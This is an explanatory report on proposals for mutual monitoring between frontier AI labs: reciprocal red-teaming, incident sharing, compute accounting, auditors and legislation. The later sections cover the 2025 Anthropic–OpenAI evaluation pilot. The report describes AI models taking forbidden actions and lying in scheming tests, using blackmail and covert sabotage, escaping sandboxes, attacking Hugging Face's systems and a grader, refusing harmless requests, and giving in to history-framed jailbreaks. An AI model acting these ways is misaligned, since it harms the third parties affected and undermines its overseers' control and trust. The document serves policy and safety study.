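# Mutual monitoring agreements between AI labs

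## What mutual monitoring between AI labs is

Under a mutual monitoring agreement between AI labs, competing developers give one another evidence about their models, safety failures, computing power or working practices. The parties would be frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The labs had announced no full agreement of this kind by early December 2026, but they had tried some parts of one and negotiated other parts.

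The case for such agreements starts from competition, because a lab that slows down to test its models more carefully may lose ground to one that doesn't. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say this is why no company can credibly slow down alone, and why the labs want a way to verify that everyone is slowing down at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares states to players in a prisoner's dilemma, as economists do with firms. Both players would gain from cooperating, but neither dares to because each expects the other to cheat. If each can see what the other is doing, a deal becomes possible. States can use satellites and intelligence services to watch an unwilling rival, but a lab can lawfully do little more than try out a competitor's public products, so it depends much more on what the competitor agrees to show.

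In the strict sense, monitoring is only collecting evidence, though the word is often used for the whole process. Verification is testing a claim against evidence that the lab making the claim does not fully control. Enforcement is acting on a breach. These terms come from arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, while verification involves a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is complying. Labs could monitor each other without verifying anything if none of them made a claim precise enough to test.

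### The four arrangements

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or a safeguard fail to find its weaknesses. In reciprocal red-teaming, two labs do this to each other's models. Each lab gives the other access, usually through an API, which lets the tester send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without seeing its inner workings or its training. The tester then reports its findings to the lab that owns the model. Felstead (2025) gives the main reason for doing this in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal study of cooperation between labs. Each lab's own tests have blind spots, and another lab's tests are likely to have different ones.

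Incident sharing means telling other labs about safety failures and near misses so that they can avoid repeating them. It differs from incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since March 2025 its members have had a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or steal models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement has no category for a lab's own accidents, although an accident may well reveal a weakness that the agreement covers.

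Compute is the processing power that labs use to train, test and run their models. Under compute accounting, a lab records how much compute it has and how it uses it, and gives others the totals in a form they can check. The unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour, and different chips are converted to a common standard. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each lab publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked the figures. In one of their invented examples, a lab spends 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable, 19% on serving customers, and 4% on software that watches for misuse.

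A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation in which the employee remains employed by the first. Under such an arrangement, an engineer from one lab would be posted to another, see some of its work, and tell the home company whether the host was keeping its promises. The closest existing practice is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes a version proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026, in which the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. The main difference from a secondment is that these evaluators would not work for a competitor.

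### What an agreement has to fix

Any agreement that goes beyond collecting evidence has to specify five things: the claim, the evidence that bears on it, how the other side gets that evidence, who acts as judge, and what happens after a breach. For example, a lab might claim to its rivals, "We have trained no model above the agreed size since June."

In this claim, "size" could mean the number of adjustable values inside a model or the amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). If the labs choose arithmetic and set the limit at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they still have to decide whether more training for a model finished in May makes it a new model, and what to do about a run that began in May and ended in July. Better-drafted claims tend to be narrower. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a group that builds verification tools,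 gives the example that a given stock of compute is used only for inference (running finished models) and not for training.

The claim about size is also negative, and Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the basic difficulties of verification. A lab can't prove the claim with any single document, because it has to account for everything its chips have done since June, and one hidden run would refute it.

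For the evidence, some rough arithmetic helps. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in training, and a lab might get 40% of that in practice. One GPU-hour then yields

0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP,

so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips. Imagine that the lab owns the equivalent of a million H100s. Over half a year they supply about 4.4 billion GPU-hours, and the forbidden run would be 1.6% of the total. Dean and Larsen estimate that a strengthened audit could hold the error in their kind of accounts to about 6% against a lab that was trying hard to cheat. They designed it to measure how a lab divides its compute, not to catch a single run, and at this limit it would be too coarse. With a limit ten times higher, the forbidden run would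 take up 16% of the total and be far harder to hide. So the lower the limit, the finer the accounting has to be.

Published shares would not be enough in either case, since a large share for research could be one enormous run or thousands of small ones. The checker needs the log of individual jobs. That log has to cover small sites as well as large ones if Harack and colleagues are right to plan for a future in which developers can spread one training run over several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

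The access a monitor needs depends on what it is checking. The API access used for red-teaming would hardly help it measure training compute, because a model's answers reveal little about how much was used. The monitor would have to read the logs, compare them with a count of the chips, and probably talk to the engineers. Labs sometimes give outsiders this level of access. Under agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluation groups, the assessors can receive source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI granted that access for other purposes, mostly to test how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, but much the same material would help to trace a large training run.

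Someone then has to judge whether the evidence shows a breach. Harack and colleagues call the party demonstrating its compliance the Prover and the party examining the evidence the Verifier, and in a mutual agreement every lab is both. Suppose the checker finds 50 million GPU-hours with no usable label. That is less than the forbidden run needs, but it might be most of a concealed run, or the logging system might be broken. A rival acting as judge has a motive to call it a breach, especially if that would free the rival from its own limit. An auditor who wants its contract renewed has a motive to accept an innocent explanation. The labs can choose between these biases or give the decision to a government or a joint body.

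To penalize breaches, Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of frontier developers, and move as soon as possible to something with stronger liability, such as financial disclosures. This would punish a lab more for misreporting a training run than for the run that broke the limit. Rivals could add a penalty by declaring that one lab's breach releases all the others from the limit. This penalty is easy to impose, but it brings back the race that the agreement was supposed to slow.

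### Reassurance and secrecy

Evidence that would reassure a rival is often evidence the rival could use to compete. The log that Dean and Larsen describe records each research job's owner, chip type, and time window, and the code and datasets it used. A competitor who read the whole log could check the claim about model size, but would also learn which experiments the lab had thought worth repeating at scale and what it had trained on. These are among the things a frontier lab most wants to keep to itself. Harack and colleagues describe a similar "transparency-security tradeoff" between states, where the openness that compliance requires seems to make a state less secure.

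Labs already have this problem with outsiders who are not their competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 account of talks between evaluators and the labs, cites people close to the matter who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from serving two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. These sources are anonymous, and Anthropic disputed the report's account of how much control it had sought over what evaluators publish. If labs worry that a neutral evaluator might later talk to a rival, they have more reason to worry about a seconded engineer whom the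 rival employs.

Labs can reduce the conflict in several ways, each with a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets recipients use what they learn only for nine listed kinds of safety and security work. The sender can't easily check whether they comply, and one permitted use, making training data to fix known safety gaps, is close to ordinary model development. Under a draft contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, neither company would keep the other's data after testing, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. This would not stop testers from remembering what they saw. Dean and Larsen's public figures are summaries, which protect secrets well but lack the detail needed to answer the question about model size. To address this, they propose an auditor who sees the details and reports only the result, but the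 rival must then trust the auditor.

Labs give up much less by sharing some kinds of evidence than others. A description of a new jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, helps every lab defend itself and reveals little about how the sender builds its models. Labs would give up the most by sharing training code. It therefore makes sense that the Forum's members began by sharing information about weaknesses and threats, but the Forum warns that even this sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear a competitive disadvantage.

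### From the 2025 pilot to the December 2026 audit dates

The Forum's agreement was a few months old when two of its members first tested each other's models. The main events since then are these:

- In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and in August they published the results in parallel reports, by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and by OpenAI (2025).
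- Earlier in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding contract for further tests, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report that appeared in September.
- In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.
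- On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe.
- On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen published their plan for compute accounting.
- On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the six companies would each hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

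The Forum's information-sharing agreement is the one part of this that clearly exists as a standing arrangement between rivals, though Felstead points out that outsiders know little about how it works. Two labs red-teamed each other in the 2025 pilot. That was monitoring more than verification, because neither lab had made a specific claim for the other to test.

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a contract that might have made cross-testing routine, but neither company has announced signing it. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, the original report, describes the talks in the past tense, while Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes them as ongoing. The standards body is also still only a plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports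 that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Compute accounting between labs is only a proposal, and secondment between rivals has hardly even been proposed. The closest detailed plan, in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would put inspectors from the United States and China inside the labs, rather than engineers from competing companies. The December audits will take place if the companies keep to their dates, but each lab will hire its own auditor, and the announced terms do not require any lab to show a rival anything. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the terms also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

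## Who should watch the labs

Auditors could check on AI labs, and six companies have promised to hire them by the end of December. Some people would instead give the job to rival labs, governments, or independent evaluators who see far more than an ordinary auditor does. Others distrust any scheme that the labs design for themselves. One person can hold several of these positions. Between September and November 2026, for example, Amodei argued for outside evaluators, common standards among competitors, and legislation.

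### Rival labs

The first argument for having rival labs do the monitoring is that they have people who know how to build a frontier model and enough computing power to run large experiments, and proper testing requires both. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he wrote that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the organisation would need world-class technical staff and compute for large-scale testing. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or funding to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch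 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They are not neutral judges, however, because the office tests their products.

Rivals also build similar systems and have had similar accidents. Anthropic has disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's at Hugging Face, in which its Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An engineer who has traced such an escape at one company has a good idea where to look for the next one at another. This adds to Felstead's argument about blind spots, since a rival brings experience of what went wrong with a comparable model as well as a different set of tests.

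Monitoring between competitors is also reciprocal. A lab that opens its models to an outside evaluator gets a report in return, whereas a lab that opens them to a competitor also gets to examine the competitor's models. It loses that access if it stops cooperating, so each side has a reason to continue even without a regulator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a public interest in cooperation too. He told a conference in September that it was great for the industry to want to coordinate and to make sure it had enough time to work safely, and that people get very scared at any implication that some companies might not do the right thing.

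The lab leaders who called for coordination in September did not ask competitors to police one another. Amodei wants companies to set standards together while legislation is pending, but in a passage in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects this to go better if permanent outside evaluators can verify what each company does. Their caution makes sense, because a rival has a motive to call something a breach, and two labs that test each other every few months could both learn to write mild reports, each knowing that its own turn comes next. So the case for using rivals is stronger when they only run the tests than when they also judge the results.

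### Independent evaluators

The best-known plan for outside evaluators is in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Two developments had convinced him that the industry needed to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. This had been happening since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with equally bad aims could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

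Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training altogether. The plan has three steps. Frontier companies would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, needing government support for the parts that raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order, but he calls the evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else.

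The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Most of this requires more than API access. For example, testing a model would not reveal whether a lab had kept a promise not to use the model in its own research for two weeks. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

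Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, which he said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too. In November OpenAI brought in four groups of assessors, but many safety researchers consider the terms much narrower than what Altman pledged, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

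The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, also wants auditors to have deep access to information that labs do not publish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, describes evaluation as part of a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find, and test again before deciding whether to release it. An outsider can take part in that cycle only by seeing the model and the attempted fixes while both are still secret. Outsiders may also have specialist knowledge that a lab's staff lack.

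Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their access to the labs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier set of proposals for legislation, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. But Tom's Guide reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. It is doubtful that this choice meets the standard in Anthropic's own proposal.

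Even an independent evaluator with full access would have to use immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more for systems of many interacting models than for single models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were such a system.

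### Governments

Rival labs and independent evaluators need a lab's permission to inspect it, but a government can compel an inspection and stop a lab that fails.

In late July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

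OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A count using staff numbers from LinkedIn found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. Mowshowitz notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, argued for making decisions about pace democratically, which he said would require the public and policymakers to know more about how labs train models and use them internally. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger.

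Four months later Amodei published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still puts some faith in what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's safety practices because recruits and customers care about them. But he adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

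- Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to publish serious incidents that their models cause.
- A government agency, or third parties that it authorizes, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a model's release, internal use or training if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
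- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's, so that they could see how a company's safety measures work in practice.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching standards of safety and security.

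In a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. It also plans to try a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days, compared with the 60 or 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. This gap fits the usual argument for regulation, that a company will accept a short delay alone but a long one only if its competitors have to accept it too. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

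*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and its latest version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt stricter rules. Proposals published there in November include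 independent monitors for labs and emergency shutdowns.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further. Their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might then build the technology first.

The main weakness of the case for governments is that none of these proposals is law. Amodei concedes that legislation takes time while AI advances quickly, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Labs that support regulation in general may also resist specific rules. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected to a draft bill from Anthropic because it would override significant parts of state law and make it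 very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Amodei answered Calvin at length, and in the November essay he says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as the one-page White House Accord of 29 September. The president signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI business, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

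Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
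3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Only the third layer reaches outside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor using a different method, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results. The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and carries no penalties, though its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating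 ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The 3 December meeting set deadlines for the promises. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Stan reports that each will also aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. These dates make the commitments easier to check, although a company that misses one risks embarrassment rather than a fine. The auditors are due a month before the companies' minimum standards have to be in place, so they may start work without a settled standard to audit against.

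### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a body of their own, and press reports contain much more about it than the companies said publicly in September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI confirmed the joint work in a statement on 15 September. The idea came from Hassabis, who had linked his proposal to Amodei's essay in a public post three days earlier. These statements show that the companies were seriously interested in such a body.

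Most of the details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. OpenAI's confirmation came nine days earlier, so it does not cover the name, the launch date or the lack of government oversight.

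The reported plan differs on that last point from Hassabis's proposal for a body with US government backing. Stan explains that the labs had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The change weakens the comparison with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most firms that sell securities to the American public have to belong to FINRA, whereas a lab could presumably leave a purely private body.

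Reports also differ about what the body would do. ETV Bharat says its main task would be to set practical benchmarks for safety commitments that the three companies have already made, and that the companies are still considering whether it should assess models itself. Stan cites reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would be a useful addition to the Accord because it would give the auditors each company hires a common standard to meet. But nobody has said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, and Meta may not join. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. He did, however, call the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

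### Critics of lab-led schemes

Some critics of these schemes fear that the leading labs will write rules too burdensome for anyone else to follow, while others fear that the rules will be too weak to restrain the leading labs.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but in a blog post quoted by CNA he disputes who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, also sees a possible barrier to smaller competitors. Ferguson's position is unusual because he is also a vice chair of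 the White House task force that agreed the December dates with the six companies.

A ten-million-dollar audit is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but could bankrupt a start-up. Amodei's principles apply only at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most small companies, but a challenger would become subject to them just as it began to catch up. The effect on competitors depends on the arrangement. A third company loses little if two labs test each other's models, though it may miss out on what they learn. It has much more reason to object if those labs set the standard that every developer has to meet, or agree on how fast the industry may move.

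Karpf (2026) makes the complaint about weak promises most fully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He does not think a company in that position can be trusted to restrain its own industry. Karpf also rejects the comparison with banking in a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because they are backed by serious government penalties, while an evaluator invited in by a lab has no similar backing. In September, Sanders made a related demand for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards.

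Both sides can cite Anthropic's later conduct. The company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, a real setback for a company in a race. But it chose the length of the delay itself and went ahead with its share sale in November. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that sets its own limits can also change them when they become burdensome.

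### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to six questions about how monitoring would work in practice.

- **What do a rival's tests find?** If another lab regularly catches faults that the owner and the outside evaluators missed, that is a strong reason to involve rivals despite their conflicts of interest. If it mostly finds the same faults, a lab gains little by showing a competitor its models.
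- **Do labs disclose their failures?** Altman has called for a culture of transparent reporting about accidents. Voluntary sharing will work only if labs also report the accidents that embarrass them most, and people who doubt that they will do so have reason to want a legal duty.
- **Can anyone count the compute?** The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recalls that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training its own successor looks, from outside, much like one that is answering customers' questions. A limit on the pace of development would need evidence from inside.
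- **What does an insider see?** Amodei's plan depends on evaluators seeing enough of a lab's daily work to notice a broken promise. An evaluator who sees only the documents and people that the lab selects may do little better than an outside tester.
- **What does the law allow?** Competition law might let labs test each other's models but forbid them to agree on how fast to develop new ones. In that case they could watch each other without being able to make the agreement that the watching was meant to support.
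- **Would anyone punish a breach?** Karpf expects only a government to do it effectively. Supporters of mutual monitoring have to show that a lab would suffer enough from losing its reputation, or its view of its rivals' models, to keep its word when breaking it would put the lab ahead.

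## What a lab can learn by red-teaming a rival's models

The 2025 pilot between Anthropic and OpenAI is the only public trial of reciprocal red-teaming so far. It provides the best evidence yet on whether a rival finds faults that a model's owner missed, and it shows how easily a tester can misjudge an unfamiliar model.

### The 2025 pilot

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab also tested its own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the Claude models could do the same when a tester switched the feature on. Newer models have since surpassed all six, so the scores are now useful mainly as a record of how such an exercise works.

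Both labs ran their tests through the public APIs. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that block dangerous requests from outside the model, because they would have interrupted the other lab's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add further instructions and filters. Bowman and colleagues write that the labs exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

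Anthropic's most laborious test used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse harmful requests. Working from 250 short instructions, the auditor invented situations, played the user, and made up the files and tool outputs that the tested model saw. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, nearly always without information identifying the tested model. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on which situations the instructions covered, but they think clear gaps between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

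GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with plainly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic had expected, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. In most cases the auditor only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and the auditor had to give it a more elaborate excuse, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the worst conversations, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions once the user ignored the advice. But o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

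Anthropic's other tests gave more mixed results. In one set of fictional scenarios where a model could get its way through blackmail, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their rates can't be compared directly with the others. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, and a second model watches for suspicious behavior. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. A different auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 times on each model, got harmful advice from all six. On this test o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models, so its lead depended partly on the choice of test.

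OpenAI first tested whether models put an operator's instructions above a user's. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly at keeping a password secret, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users pressed them to break the operator's rules. To test jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, and the disguise that worked best on them was rephrasing a request as a question about history. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as failures and had done so more often for Claude.

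OpenAI tested for false statements by asking factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and were wrong more often. On one quiz, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

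The last group of tests looked for scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action and may then lie about it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had built 13 simulated tasks, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times per model. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a restricted tool, and the model later finds that the tool would produce a much better result. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Mint later wrote that the pilot had found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers, a stronger conclusion than OpenAI drew.

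Both labs warned against exact comparisons because each used tests it had built for its own models. Anthropic gave OpenAI's models their tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations as a result. Anthropic's software also failed to carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and it could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. OpenAI's staff had found many of their attacks by probing OpenAI's models, so the attacks could miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. An unfamiliar tester can therefore make a rival's model look worse or better than it is.

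By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better. Anthropic said it had made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy with Claude Opus 4.1. To reduce sycophancy, it said, it had also changed the standing instructions it gives its models. Neither company attributed these changes to the other's findings. GPT-5 appeared only weeks after the testing ended, so most of the work on it must already have been under way.

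OpenAI wrote that the faults Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. The clearest additions were tests in areas such as whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The pilot therefore gives only modest support to the idea that rivals find faults a model's developer misses. It was more useful for confirming existing priorities and checking the tests themselves. Anthropic expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organizing and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought releasing its tests publicly would reach more developers.

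### The 2026 draft contract

The contract that the two companies' lawyers discussed in 2026 would have made most of the pilot's conditions legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

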